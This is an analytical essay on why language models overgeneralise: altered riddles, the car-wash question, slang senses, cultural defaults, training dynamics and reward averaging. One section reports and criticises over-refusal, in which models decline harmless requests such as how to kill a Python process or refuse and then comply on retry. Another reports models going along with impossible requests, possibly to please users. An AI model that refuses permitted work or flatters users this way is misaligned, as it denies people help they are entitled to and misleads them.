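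Others argue that advice should reflect the norms of the user's community. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) argue that how to act in a social situation depends on relationships and shared expectations as well as individual preferences. The woman may have to go on living among people who disapprove of her choice, and advice that ignores them could leave her worse off. On this view, cultural communities are a useful middle level between one standard for everyone and a separate standard for each user.

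However, it is hard to know what a community's norms imply for a particular case. Yao and colleagues surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and found that general questionnaires about values only weakly predicted people's priorities in concrete situations. Their results also depended on which subgroups they included. A model that followed the average answers to a Korean values survey could therefore give advice that many Koreans would reject. Even if the model identified the majority view, that view might be unfair to the person asking.

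A third option is to ask the woman how much her career, her marriage and her families' approval matter to her, since only she knows. This fits Anthropic's stated aim that Claude should treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. Pawar and colleagues similarly recommend that a model tell users what it is assuming about them from their names, so that they can correct it.

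But questions take time, and they also steer the conversation. "Would your husband accept part-time work?" leads in a different direction from "Do you have savings of your own?" Even after asking questions, a model still needs values to decide how to respond to a father who wants help pressuring his daughter into a marriage.

A model can combine parts of all three views by telling the woman that she is entitled to keep her career, taking account of the law and her families' likely reactions, and asking what she is willing to risk. The case is harder if she replies that she would rather give up the job than upset her husband. Arguing with her may impose the model's own values, but simply agreeing may reinforce the pressure she complained about.

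## When does a familiar pattern override the details of a request?

People can reasonably disagree about what to tell a woman whose husband wants her to give up her job, but many other requests have a clear right answer. A model can still get these wrong because they resemble more common requests. A detail in the message changes the answer, but the model gives the reply that would be right without that detail. The farewell breakfast in Ankara was one such case, though the model also needed to know a local custom. In most of the cases below, the message and common sense are enough to work out the right answer.

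### Puzzles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle from the 1970s, a boy is injured in a car accident with his father, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is his mother, and the riddle works because many people assume that surgeons are men. If the text explicitly says that the surgeon is the boy's father, the default answer is still "his mother", but the correct answer is "his father".

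Some models gave the riddle's usual answer, according to Mount Sinai, the New York health system whose researchers published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The riddle was meant to expose a careless assumption about surgeons, but these models had apparently learned its answer without the reason for it.

The researchers also altered a standard case from medical ethics, in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the new version, the parents have already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. A doctor who followed this advice could seek an unnecessary court order.

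Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, measured how often such errors happen. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. For example, the answer to "Has keys but can't open locks. What am I?" is a piano. The altered version describes something that has keys and can open locks, so a locksmith is a good answer and a piano is not. Nine models answered every riddle ten times. On average, they got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered versions, the models answered as if there were still a trick.

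The table shows the results in per cent. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the models saw the first 40% of each original riddle and had to continue it word for word.

| Model | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals recalled almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
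| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original, but the less likely it was to solve an altered version. Remembering the familiar answer therefore seems to interfere with solving the altered riddle. But Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered 86.0% of the altered ones correctly, so a model can memorise a riddle without repeating the familiar answer when the riddle changes.

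A group of 100 adults showed the opposite pattern, with 50.5% accuracy on the original riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions. Their most common mistake was taking an original riddle literally, which is closer to undergeneralisation.

Some of the altered riddles are strange, which may explain part of the models' difficulty. In one, the question is how a cowboy could ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Monday. People don't normally ask how something so ordinary is possible, so the question suggests a trick. It also has more than one defensible answer, since the horse could still be called Sunday, and Fascendini and colleagues accepted that answer as correct. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), another study of modified riddles, reworded its questions to narrow the range of valid answers.

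A model can favour a likely answer even when no famous puzzle is involved. Fascendini and colleagues connect their results to *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), in which McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on tasks such as decoding a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same whatever the message says, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was unlikely. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the experiment isolates the effect of an answer's likelihood because the cipher, unlike the riddles, gives no hint that the user wants a familiar answer.

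### Does more reasoning help?

The nine models in the riddle study answered without extended reasoning, an optional stage in which a model works through a problem before replying. A model that goes through the facts one by one might correctly identify the surgeon as the father.

Extended reasoning has brought modest gains. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) compared models with and without it on 100 short questions designed to trigger a wrong default answer. In one, the user's internet connection is down, and they ask whether to google the problem or call the provider. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%.

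GPT-5.4 and Claude both improved most on questions about what a speaker really wants. GPT-5.4 became worse at questions about simple physics, and Claude at questions that depend on exactly what a phrase covers. Tang suggests that the models' reasoning sometimes led them from a correct first answer to a wrong one. But each category had only five questions, so one or two questions could account for most of these changes. Average accuracy across eight models was similar in English (66.6%) and Chinese (64.0%), so the difficulty was not specific to English.

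*TuringSpace* (2026) examines what goes wrong during long reasoning by testing models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. The researchers read the reasoning behind 293 failed attempts by three open models that think at length: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B. A wrong belief typically formed in the first few steps and persisted to the end. In 66% of cases, the model relied on how such puzzles usually work, although nothing on the screen supported this. In 58 attempts, the reasoning reached all or most of the correct solution, but the model rejected it in 36 of them.

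Within each model, reliance on imagined past experience rose from 41% in the quarter of attempts with the shortest reasoning to 85% in the quarter with the longest. Longer reasoning may not cause the error, because harder puzzles probably lead to both. The analysis covers only failed attempts, so it cannot show how often reasoning corrected an attempt that began badly. It does show that a model can reason for a long time, find the right answer and still go back to the usual one.

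### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants their car washed should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking is good advice for most trips of 50 metres, but this one requires taking the car. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four assistants in the original post recommended walking. When the company Opper AI put the question to 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

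A correct answer is not conclusive either. A model may say "drive" because it has understood that the car must be there, or because it tends to recommend driving. Li and colleagues separated these explanations by changing the distance. For seven open models, they calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They compared trips to the car wash with trips to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If the need to bring the car settled the matter, s would be negative for the car wash at every distance.

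Instead, the two curves had much the same shape. In both, the preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, and the car wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving, but it had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away. These models did take some account of the car, but a short enough distance could outweigh it.

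Li and colleagues then tested ten models, including stronger ones, on 100 everyday choices. Each came in two versions that differed by a small edit, which reversed the answer that human raters preferred. Someone moving a couch, for instance, might instead be moving a lamp. The main score was

S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often the model chooses the more demanding option when it is necessary, and p_R is how often it chooses that option when it is not. A model that always recommends driving scores 0.

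Claude Opus 4.6 chose the demanding option every time it was needed, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 92% and 31%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest score, 0.876, about the same as the human raters' 0.867. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed.

Models can therefore overgeneralise in both directions. "It's close, so walk" is generally sound advice but fails when the user wants to wash their car, while "take the car to be safe" fails when they only want to buy a gift card at the car wash. On these 100 choices, all ten models made the second kind of error more often than the first. The exception was requests in which something has to be physically present. When that requirement applied, models chose correctly in only 73% of cases, compared with at least 92% for other types of requirement.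 When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, models recommended driving just 46% of the time on average.

Models scored much lower in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The study used 1,145 requests written to ask for a plan or a calculation but contain something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes many numbers, to tempt the model to start calculating. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to produce a plan 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and eight models were below 30%. Models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

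As with M-GATE's grammar test, these figures don't show how often a model would fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had already failed and rewrote those it solved. An earlier set of simplified puzzles, in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), has the same limitation, because its writers had to check that large models still gave the original puzzle's answer and try another edit if they didn't. Li and colleagues kept their 100 scenarios without first looking at any model's answers, so their results are a better guide to how widespread the problem is.

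### When a word has an unusual sense

The familiar pattern can also be the usual meaning of a single word. Aloraini and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *The BD-LSC Dataset*, tested models on ten English words that have both standard and slang senses, including "germ", "salty" and "rodent". Annotators labelled the sense of more than 12,000 uses in American texts and tweets from 1980 to 2020, and the models had to choose the right sense for each one.

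GPT-4o, the best model overall, took "germ" to mean a microbe in a sentence that begins "Stop inviting that germ to every party" and goes on to say that he ruins the mood. The party invitation and the pronoun "he" both indicate a person, so the model had enough information to recognise an insult. When a user in Seattle had "Chronic" on repeat and mentioned beats, concerts and Dr. Dre, GPT-4o chose the sense "cannabis", although the user was clearly listening to the album. It also took "salty" to describe a taste in a tweet where the word meant "annoyed".

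Overall accuracy hides much of this problem. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the right sense for 83% of the tweets, but its macro-F1 score was only 0.54. F1 combines the share of a sense's uses that the model finds with how often it is right when it chooses that sense. Macro-F1 averages this over all the senses, so a rare insult counts as much as a common literal meaning. A model that tends to fall back on the usual meaning would do well on common senses and badly on rare ones, so it can have high accuracy and a low macro-F1.

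Not every mistake followed this pattern. GPT-4o read "rodent" as an insult in a sentence about villagers whose traps had failed to stop an animal stealing their food. Aloraini and Batista-Navarro examined 100 of GPT-4o's errors and could not identify a particular cause for 37. The model may also have made some errors because it did not know the rare meaning, such as an invented expansion of "BMW" unrelated to cars. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but slang will keep producing new senses that are rare in any model's training text.

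Models can also rely on surface cues when choosing whole sentences. In *MGAL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed sentences from United Nations reports and asked 12 models to pick each missing sentence from several options. When neighbouring sentences covered similar topics, the models tended to prefer an option with a repeated name or a connective such as "however", even if the paragraph needed a sentence with a different function.

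### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model that has learned to decline requests for help with violence may refuse to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" This is a routine question, because programmers "kill" a process when they force a running program to stop. The word "kill" often appears in requests that a model should decline, but here "Python process" makes the meaning clear.

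Röttger and colleagues created XSTest in 2023 to measure how often models refuse safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. It contains 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones that it should refuse. Some of the safe prompts use words like "kill" in a harmless sense, while others ask about violent historical events or things that happen only in fiction. The unsafe prompts use similar language but ask for something harmful, such as help with killing a person.

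A safety test needs both dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them. A model that refused everything containing "kill" would look very safe if a developer tested it only on dangerous requests, and a model that answered everything would have no over-refusals. Li and colleagues found the same problem with the car wash question, where a model could get the right answer by always recommending the car.

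Over-refusal can be inconsistent. When Fascendini and colleagues asked models to continue the riddles word for word, GPT-5.4 refused for 4 of the 30 but complied with all four on the first retry. The request may have looked like an attempt to extract copyrighted text, although short riddles like these circulate freely online. If a model complies when the user repeats the same request, its earlier refusal is hard to defend as a considered judgement that the request was harmful.

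A developer might still accept some over-refusal if mistakenly answering a dangerous request would be much worse than annoying a programmer. That argument is strongest for truly ambiguous requests. It does little to justify refusing the Python question, because nobody could use the answer to hurt a person.

### Is the model correcting the user's mistake?

A model that gives the standard answer to an altered puzzle may instead be correcting a likely user error, much as it ignores spelling mistakes. Someone who types the surgeon riddle with the father as the surgeon may have misremembered it, in which case "his mother" answers the question they meant to ask. Assuming a mistake could be sensible, since far more people quote famous riddles than write altered ones.

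Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that looking for a trick is rational because riddle-like questions usually have one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether the question's content calls for a trick. This fairly describes the answers, but a model could also give them if it checked the content, noticed the change and assumed it was a mistake.

One way to tell whether a model missed the changed detail or assumed it was a mistake is to check whether its answer mentions the change. A model that assumed a mistake can say "I think you mean the version in which the surgeon's sex isn't given". One that answers "the surgeon is his mother" without comment has either missed the detail or left its assumption unstated. The riddle study cannot settle which happened, because its prompt specified "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation, which left little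 room for such a remark.

The comparison with people is also inconclusive. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so most of those who read an altered version did not know the original and could not answer it by mistake. A fairer test would check whether people who know the riddles well answer the altered question as written.

Researchers could also state in the prompt that the wording is deliberate. If the model was only correcting a supposed typing error, it should then switch to the literal answer. If the answer is still "his mother", a supposed typing error can't be the explanation. Researchers could also vary the size of the edit. Someone could plausibly type "Sunday" for "Monday", but not accidentally add a sentence stating that the parents have consented to a transfusion, so a supposed typing error is a much less convincing explanation for the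 medical case than for the cowboy.

A model's visible reasoning sometimes shows that it noticed the detail. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an altered version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, in which pairs of rabbits breed every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there will never be more than two rabbits. A model without extended reasoning got this right, but a reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as "trivial", decided that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and gave the usual sequence.

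Of these examples, this one comes closest to the charitable reading, but it is still overgeneralisation because the model detected the exception and changed it to fit the pattern, although "permanently" left no room for that interpretation. Some of Wu and colleagues' requests produced similar behaviour. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but went along with the impossible request in 44.0% of cases, compared with 13.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.1 declined in 27.1% of cases. The models may have gone along to please the user, but a plan for carrying water in a slotted spoon does not help the user.

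The charitable explanation also fails for requests that have no famous original. The car wash question was new when people first put it to models, so users were not misquoting a question about coffee. The same goes for the tweet about "Chronic". Even if some wrong answers to altered riddles are attempts to help, models must have another reason for giving the usual answer in these cases.

A model can cover both readings of the surgeon riddle by answering that the surgeon is the boy's father, as the question states, and adding that in the well-known version she is his mother. If the question is whether to override a family's refusal of treatment, a wrong guess could do real harm, so a model that suspects a mistake should ask whether the parents have in fact agreed.

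## Why does training favour broad patterns over exceptions?

When a model gives the usual answer to an altered riddle, its training text probably contained the original many times and the altered version never. Exceptions are generally rarer than cases that follow the pattern, and pretraining adjusts a model to predict text well on average, so it favours the pattern from the start. Some of this advantage fades as training continues, but the rest can last, and the way developers turn a model into an assistant can add to it.

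### Broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out how a simple network learns facts about living things. In one example, the network receives the name of an item (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and has to predict its properties. Canaries and salmon can both move, but only the canary can fly and only the salmon can swim.

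The researchers split such data into distinctions. The broadest separates animals from plants, and finer ones separate birds from fish and trees from flowers. Each distinction has a strength, s, which is larger when it accounts for more of the data. (Mathematically, s is a singular value of the table of correlations between items and properties.) The network learns a distinction according to

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

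Here t is training time, a(t) is how strongly the network represents the distinction at that time, and a₀ is the small value it starts from. The constant e is about 2.718, and τ sets the time scale, which is longer if the network learns in smaller steps. The S-shaped curve stays near a₀ for a while, then rises quickly and levels off at s.

Setting a(t) to s/2 gives the time at which the network has half learned a distinction:

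t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned a distinction of strength 4 at about t = 1.04, and one of strength 1 at about t = 3.45. At t = 2, it has learned almost all of the stronger distinction but only about 5% of the weaker one.

Partway through training, the network treats exceptions as typical. It learns to tell animals from plants before it can tell birds from fish, so its prediction that salmon can fly, as canaries do, rises somewhat and later falls. Children also make mistakes that nobody taught them, such as saying that worms have bones. Saxe and colleagues explain the network's error as a side effect of reducing the total error as fast as possible, since a change that improves most predictions can temporarily make a few worse.

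Learning broad distinctions before narrow ones depends on the network having two layers of weights. The size of each layer's adjustments depends on the weights in the other layer, so once the network starts to learn a distinction, it learns it faster. A network with one layer learns all the distinctions at roughly the same time, and the researchers prove that it never goes through a stage of predicting that salmon can fly.

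The formula explains the order of learning but not why some errors last. Given enough time, a(t) approaches s for every distinction, and the network learns that salmon don't fly. A lasting error must have another cause, such as training that stops too early. If training stopped at about t = 23, for instance, a distinction of strength 0.1 would be only half learned.

This network is linear, unlike real language models, and the derivation also assumes very small starting weights and small learning steps. An earlier simulation of a nonlinear network showed the same order, with animals and plants separating first and individual species last. But that network was small too, and it learned from a tidy list of facts rather than from text.

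### Rare cases have to be memorised

A learner cannot infer "went" from other verbs, so it has to memorise that form separately. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the same is true of rare cases in general.

He considers data made up of many small groups, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles. A few groups are common and many are rare, which statisticians call a long tail, so in a collection of n examples some groups will appear exactly once. A lone example may come from a group that makes up about one in n of all cases, which is likely to come up again, so remembering the example is useful. It may also come from a group so rare that the learner will hardly ever meet it again. One example isn't enough to tell which. Because groups of the first sort add up to a substantial share of all cases, a learner has to memorise both sorts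 of example to be as accurate as possible.

Feldman measures memorisation by comparing two training runs:

memorisation = P(correct on the example, if trained with it) − P(correct on it, if trained without it).

The difference would be small for "walked", because a learner could work out the form from other verbs, and close to 1 for "went".

A learner that does not memorise can make many more errors. Feldman calculates the effect for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 possible items, where the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples would be of items that appear only once. With ten possible labels, the best possible learner would be wrong about 15% of the time, and one that did not fit those single examples would be wrong about 7 percentage points more often. Limiting memorisation, for example by compressing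 a model or protecting the privacy of people in the training data, therefore tends to reduce accuracy most on rare groups.

A learner can also mistake a real exception for an error. A lone example is worth memorising when the learner has nothing else to go on, but if many similar examples have a different label, it is reasonable to treat the odd one out as a mistake. For example, a single text that treats "Nagy" in "Nagy Katalin" as the family name looks like an error to a learner that has not yet separated Hungarian names from English ones. The order of learning therefore matters here too, because the learner needs the finer distinction before it can recognise the example as an exception.

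The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments with images and text supported Feldman's theory, but that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. His proofs also concern assigning labels, which is simpler than writing an answer. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples need not make a model rigid, because the model can combine them to handle new cases.

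### How often must a model see a fact?

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled how often each fact appeared in a model's training data. They invented 20,000 people, wrote biographies giving details such as birth city and employer, and mixed these into ordinary web text. Some people appeared once and others up to 256 times. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100.

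The usual measure of progress in pretraining, the average prediction error over all the text, hardly reflects such gaps because frequent facts dominate it. In a version of the experiment without web text, the researchers divided the people into nine groups of equal size by how often they appeared, and the most frequent group supplied half of the words that stated facts. In the web-text version, models trained with less precise arithmetic, which saves computing power, needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, yet their average error was only about 2% higher.

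These models had fewer than 100 million weights, so the exact thresholds will differ in larger ones. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used models with 360 million weights and tested them with multiple-choice questions about invented facts. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. If pretraining fails to share knowledge across languages, as the title states, a custom that Igbo texts describe hundreds of times may still be hard for a model to recall in English.

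It is well established that models tend to learn common facts better than rare ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites earlier research showing that larger models still have a significant gap between common and rare knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. It derives a minimum error rate from the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data. However, frequency does not fully determine what a model learns. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts models gained and lost during training, and found that they learned some that had appeared no more than ten times in a stretch of training and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times.

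Current models show a similar weakness with new words. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on recent Korean coinages. The five models it examined year by year could define only 13% to 30% of the words from the last year of their training data, when little text would yet have contained them. GPT-5.6 Sol defined 57.5% of the words that appeared before its training data ended and 19.5% of later ones, some of which it could presumably work out from their parts. When the prompt included one sentence using the word, these figures rose to 70.0% and 41.5%. One example in the prompt can therefore partly make up for many missing from training.

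Overgeneralisation differs from simply not knowing a new word or an invented person's employer, because an exception usually competes with a more common answer. A model may have seen a local custom described ten times and the more common custom ten thousand times, so even if it has partly learned the local custom, it has learned the common one much better.

### From a majority to every answer

A model that has learned both the pattern and the exception still has to choose what to write. Suppose a user asks what to take to dinner at a neighbour's house, and the model gives "wine" a probability of 70% and "pastries" 30%, matching the advice in its training text. Developers can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. It turns each probability pᵢ into

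qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all the options. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the model squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. That gives wine 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. As T approaches 0, the model always picks the likeliest answer.

The last column of the table assumes that 70% of hosts would welcome wine, that the other 30% don't drink and would welcome only pastries, and that the model can't tell which kind of host the user means.

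| Setting | Wine | Pastries | Users who get suitable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| T = 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 64% |
| Always the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Always recommending wine gives good advice to 70% of people, and the model can do better only by using some detail of the request or by asking. A preference for the common answer therefore isn't simply a flaw in the method, but everyone who gets bad advice is visiting a host who doesn't drink. Sampling at T = 1 reproduces the variety of the training text without matching the answers to the right people, so most of the pastry recommendations go to people whose hosts would have liked wine.

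Longer answers magnify the effect. Suppose a description of a wedding involves three independent choices, such as the dress, the food and the music, and the usual option for each has a probability of 70% at T = 1. Then 34% of descriptions will be typical in all three respects. This rises to 60% at T = 0.5, and to 100% if the model always picks the most likely option.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which discusses diversity in model outputs, cites studies in which outputs converged on Anglocentric identities and values. Temperature cannot fully explain uniform answers, because extra randomness did not make GPT-4's answers as varied as people's in the study of identity groups. A higher temperature gives more weight to every unlikely continuation, including nonsense, and it does little for an exception that the model gives almost no probability.

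### Do multilingual models work in English?

If a model handles every language partly through English, patterns from English text could affect its answers in Korean or Arabic. Researchers have looked for this by examining models' internal processing.

A model processes text in a series of layers, then converts the final layer's activity into probabilities for the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies that conversion to earlier layers, to show which words would be most probable at that stage. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used it while Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat. Before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", the logit lens gave "water", "lake" and "sun" in its middle layers. It did not give English equivalents for grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

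The tendency held more generally for nouns and verbs in the four models the researchers tested. It was strongest in Gemma 2, the least multilingual, and weakest in Aya 23, the most multilingual. They also pushed models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a pattern of activity to their internal states. Patterns derived from English sentences generally worked better than those derived from the language the model was writing in.

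A study in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, supports a more moderate view. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that largely the same internal features represented smallness and oppositeness in all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. English still had an advantage, because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English output words. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

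The logit lens may make models look more English than they are. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same internal states and got different results. The plain logit lens showed the most English. A version with a correction for each layer showed less, and so did a method that compares each state with typical states for each language instead of converting it into words. The researchers can't say which method is right, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The disagreement would make sense if, as the Haiku study suggests, models largely share concepts across languages but turn them into words most easily in English, because the logit lens examines that step.

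A shared space does not have to be built around English either. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that a small model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese developed the same kind of shared middle layers. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) cites a finding that the main training language, usually but not always English, shapes this space.

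Learning a second language can also affect how a model represents English. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models that differed mainly in whether they learned a second language alongside English, and which one. They then measured where 1,000 English concepts fell in each model on scales such as red to white or individual to collective. The second language shifted these positions by more than they varied by chance between English-only models. The English phrase "wedding dress" might therefore be closer to red in a model that has also learned another language.

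Sharing knowledge across languages is useful when the answer is the same everywhere. A model that has learned from English text what percentage of the human body is water should be able to give the figure in Greek. But the right answer to "What is the emergency number?" depends on the country, and a model that carries "911" over from English text may mislead someone who asks in Greek. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, measured both effects in Gemma 3 12B, using four methods that bring a model's languages closer together. One method raised accuracy on universal questions by 1.9 percentage points but lowered it by 3.4 points on questions whose answers vary by culture. The gentlest training method gained 0.9 points on universal questions and lost the least on cultural ones. All three methods that involved further training made the model more likely to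 give an American or British answer to a question in another language. Part of the loss could be reversed, so the training had not simply deleted the local answers.

The cultural questions in that study did not name a country, so the language was the only clue. Language is an imperfect clue, since a Greek speaker in Chicago should still call 911 in an emergency, and relying on it too much is also a form of overgeneralisation. In *Language over Content* (2025), a model's internal processing was more similar for questions about different countries in the same language than for questions about the same country in different languages. That could help explain why a model that knows Egyptian customs in Arabic may still do badly on Moroccan ones, although the study does not test this.

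### One reward for many raters

Post-training can turn a majority preference into a fixed answer. Suppose 100 people rate two replies to the question about dinner. Seventy prefer "take wine" and 30 prefer "take pastries". Each gives 1 point to the reply they prefer and 0 to the other, so wine averages 0.7 points and pastries 0.3. A model that recommends each reply as often as the raters preferred it would average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points, whereas one that always recommends wine would average 0.7. Training for the highest average reward therefore favours recommending wine every time, even to the 30 raters who preferred pastries.

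Developers often limit this by penalising a model for moving too far from its earlier version. The best balance between reward and penalty is then

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is a reply's average reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If the model starts at 70% wine and β is 0.4, it ends at 86%. If β is 0.1, it ends at 99%. The penalty slows the move towards the majority answer but does not reverse it.

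Whether averaging favours the majority depends on what the raters record. Suppose they score replies out of 10. The 70 who prefer wine do so only slightly, and give it 6 and pastries 5. The other 30 consider wine a serious mistake, and give it 1 and pastries 9. Pastries win, with an average of 6.2 to wine's 4.5. But if the raters record only which reply they prefer, wine wins by 70 to 30, and the votes don't show how strongly the 30 object.

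The averaging also matters less when the request contains the relevant detail. If the user says that the neighbour doesn't drink, nearly all raters will choose pastries. A subtler detail might not help, because raters can only reward what they notice. A rater who doesn't know about taarof could easily give full marks to a reply that thanks the Tehran taxi driver and accepts the free ride.

It is harder to say how much of the uniformity in real models comes from ratings. In two models from the CROQ study, most of the narrowing towards a few countries came from training on example answers, before any ratings were used. Rewards for correct answers can also narrow a model's behaviour. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that models trained with such rewards to reason in other languages can drift back to their dominant language, and links this drift to internal processing that favours English.

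### Can a narrow rule teach a broad habit?

A rule that a model should always recommend professional help can cause overgeneralisation. If developers reward the model for following it even with a woman who saw her therapist that morning, they teach it to ignore the detail that makes her case different.

In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith worry about a habit of self-protection because they think training Claude in even a narrow behaviour often changes its understanding of what kind of entity it is. A model with that habit might also become evasive about legal or financial questions, which the rule never mentioned. They therefore prefer to combine good judgement with a few rules whose reasons the model understands, and they expect this to generalise better than unexplained constraints. They present this as their current understanding and don't describe an experiment to support it.

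The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku gives some support to the idea that training on particular cases can create a general tendency. In Haiku, features for specific kinds of harm activated more general features for harmful requests, which led to a refusal. The researchers found very few refusal features when they built their tools from pretraining data alone. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model about many separate harms and that later training connects these to a general response. If so, this could also contribute to over-refusal.

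"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes another broad default in how Haiku handles questions about people. Features for "can't answer" were active by default whenever a user asked the assistant a question, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppressed them. With an unknown name, Michael Batkin, they stayed active and the model declined to answer. A familiar name thus blocks the default rather as "went" blocks "goed", but it can do so even when the model can't answer correctly. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write, probably because his name was familiar enough to suppress the features although the model had not learned which papers were his.

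Other evidence suggests that the effects of training do not always spread so far. Haiku refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, which produces a toxic gas, but it was willing to advertise either one alone. In the dialect research, a broader effect would have been welcome, because GPT-3.5's more positive statements about African Americans did not come with significantly better associations with their dialect.

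None of this tests whether a rule changes a model's picture of itself. Researchers could test that more directly by training three copies of a model, one to follow the rule about professional help without exception, one to follow it with an explanation of its purpose, and one to use judgement. They could then ask all three about contracts or investments. If only the first had become evasive, that would support both the worry about unexplained rules and the case for explaining them. If none had, the rule's main harm would be that it leads models to give bad advice to people like the woman with the therapist.

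## Is a missed distinction absent from the model or present but unused?

A model that suggests wine for every dinner may never have learned that some hosts don't drink, or it may have learned this and failed to use it. The advice is equally bad either way, but the remedy differs. If the knowledge is absent, someone has to supply it, for instance with more texts in the training data. More texts may achieve little when the model already has the knowledge, so a developer should instead try to bring it out, such as with a better prompt or different post-training.

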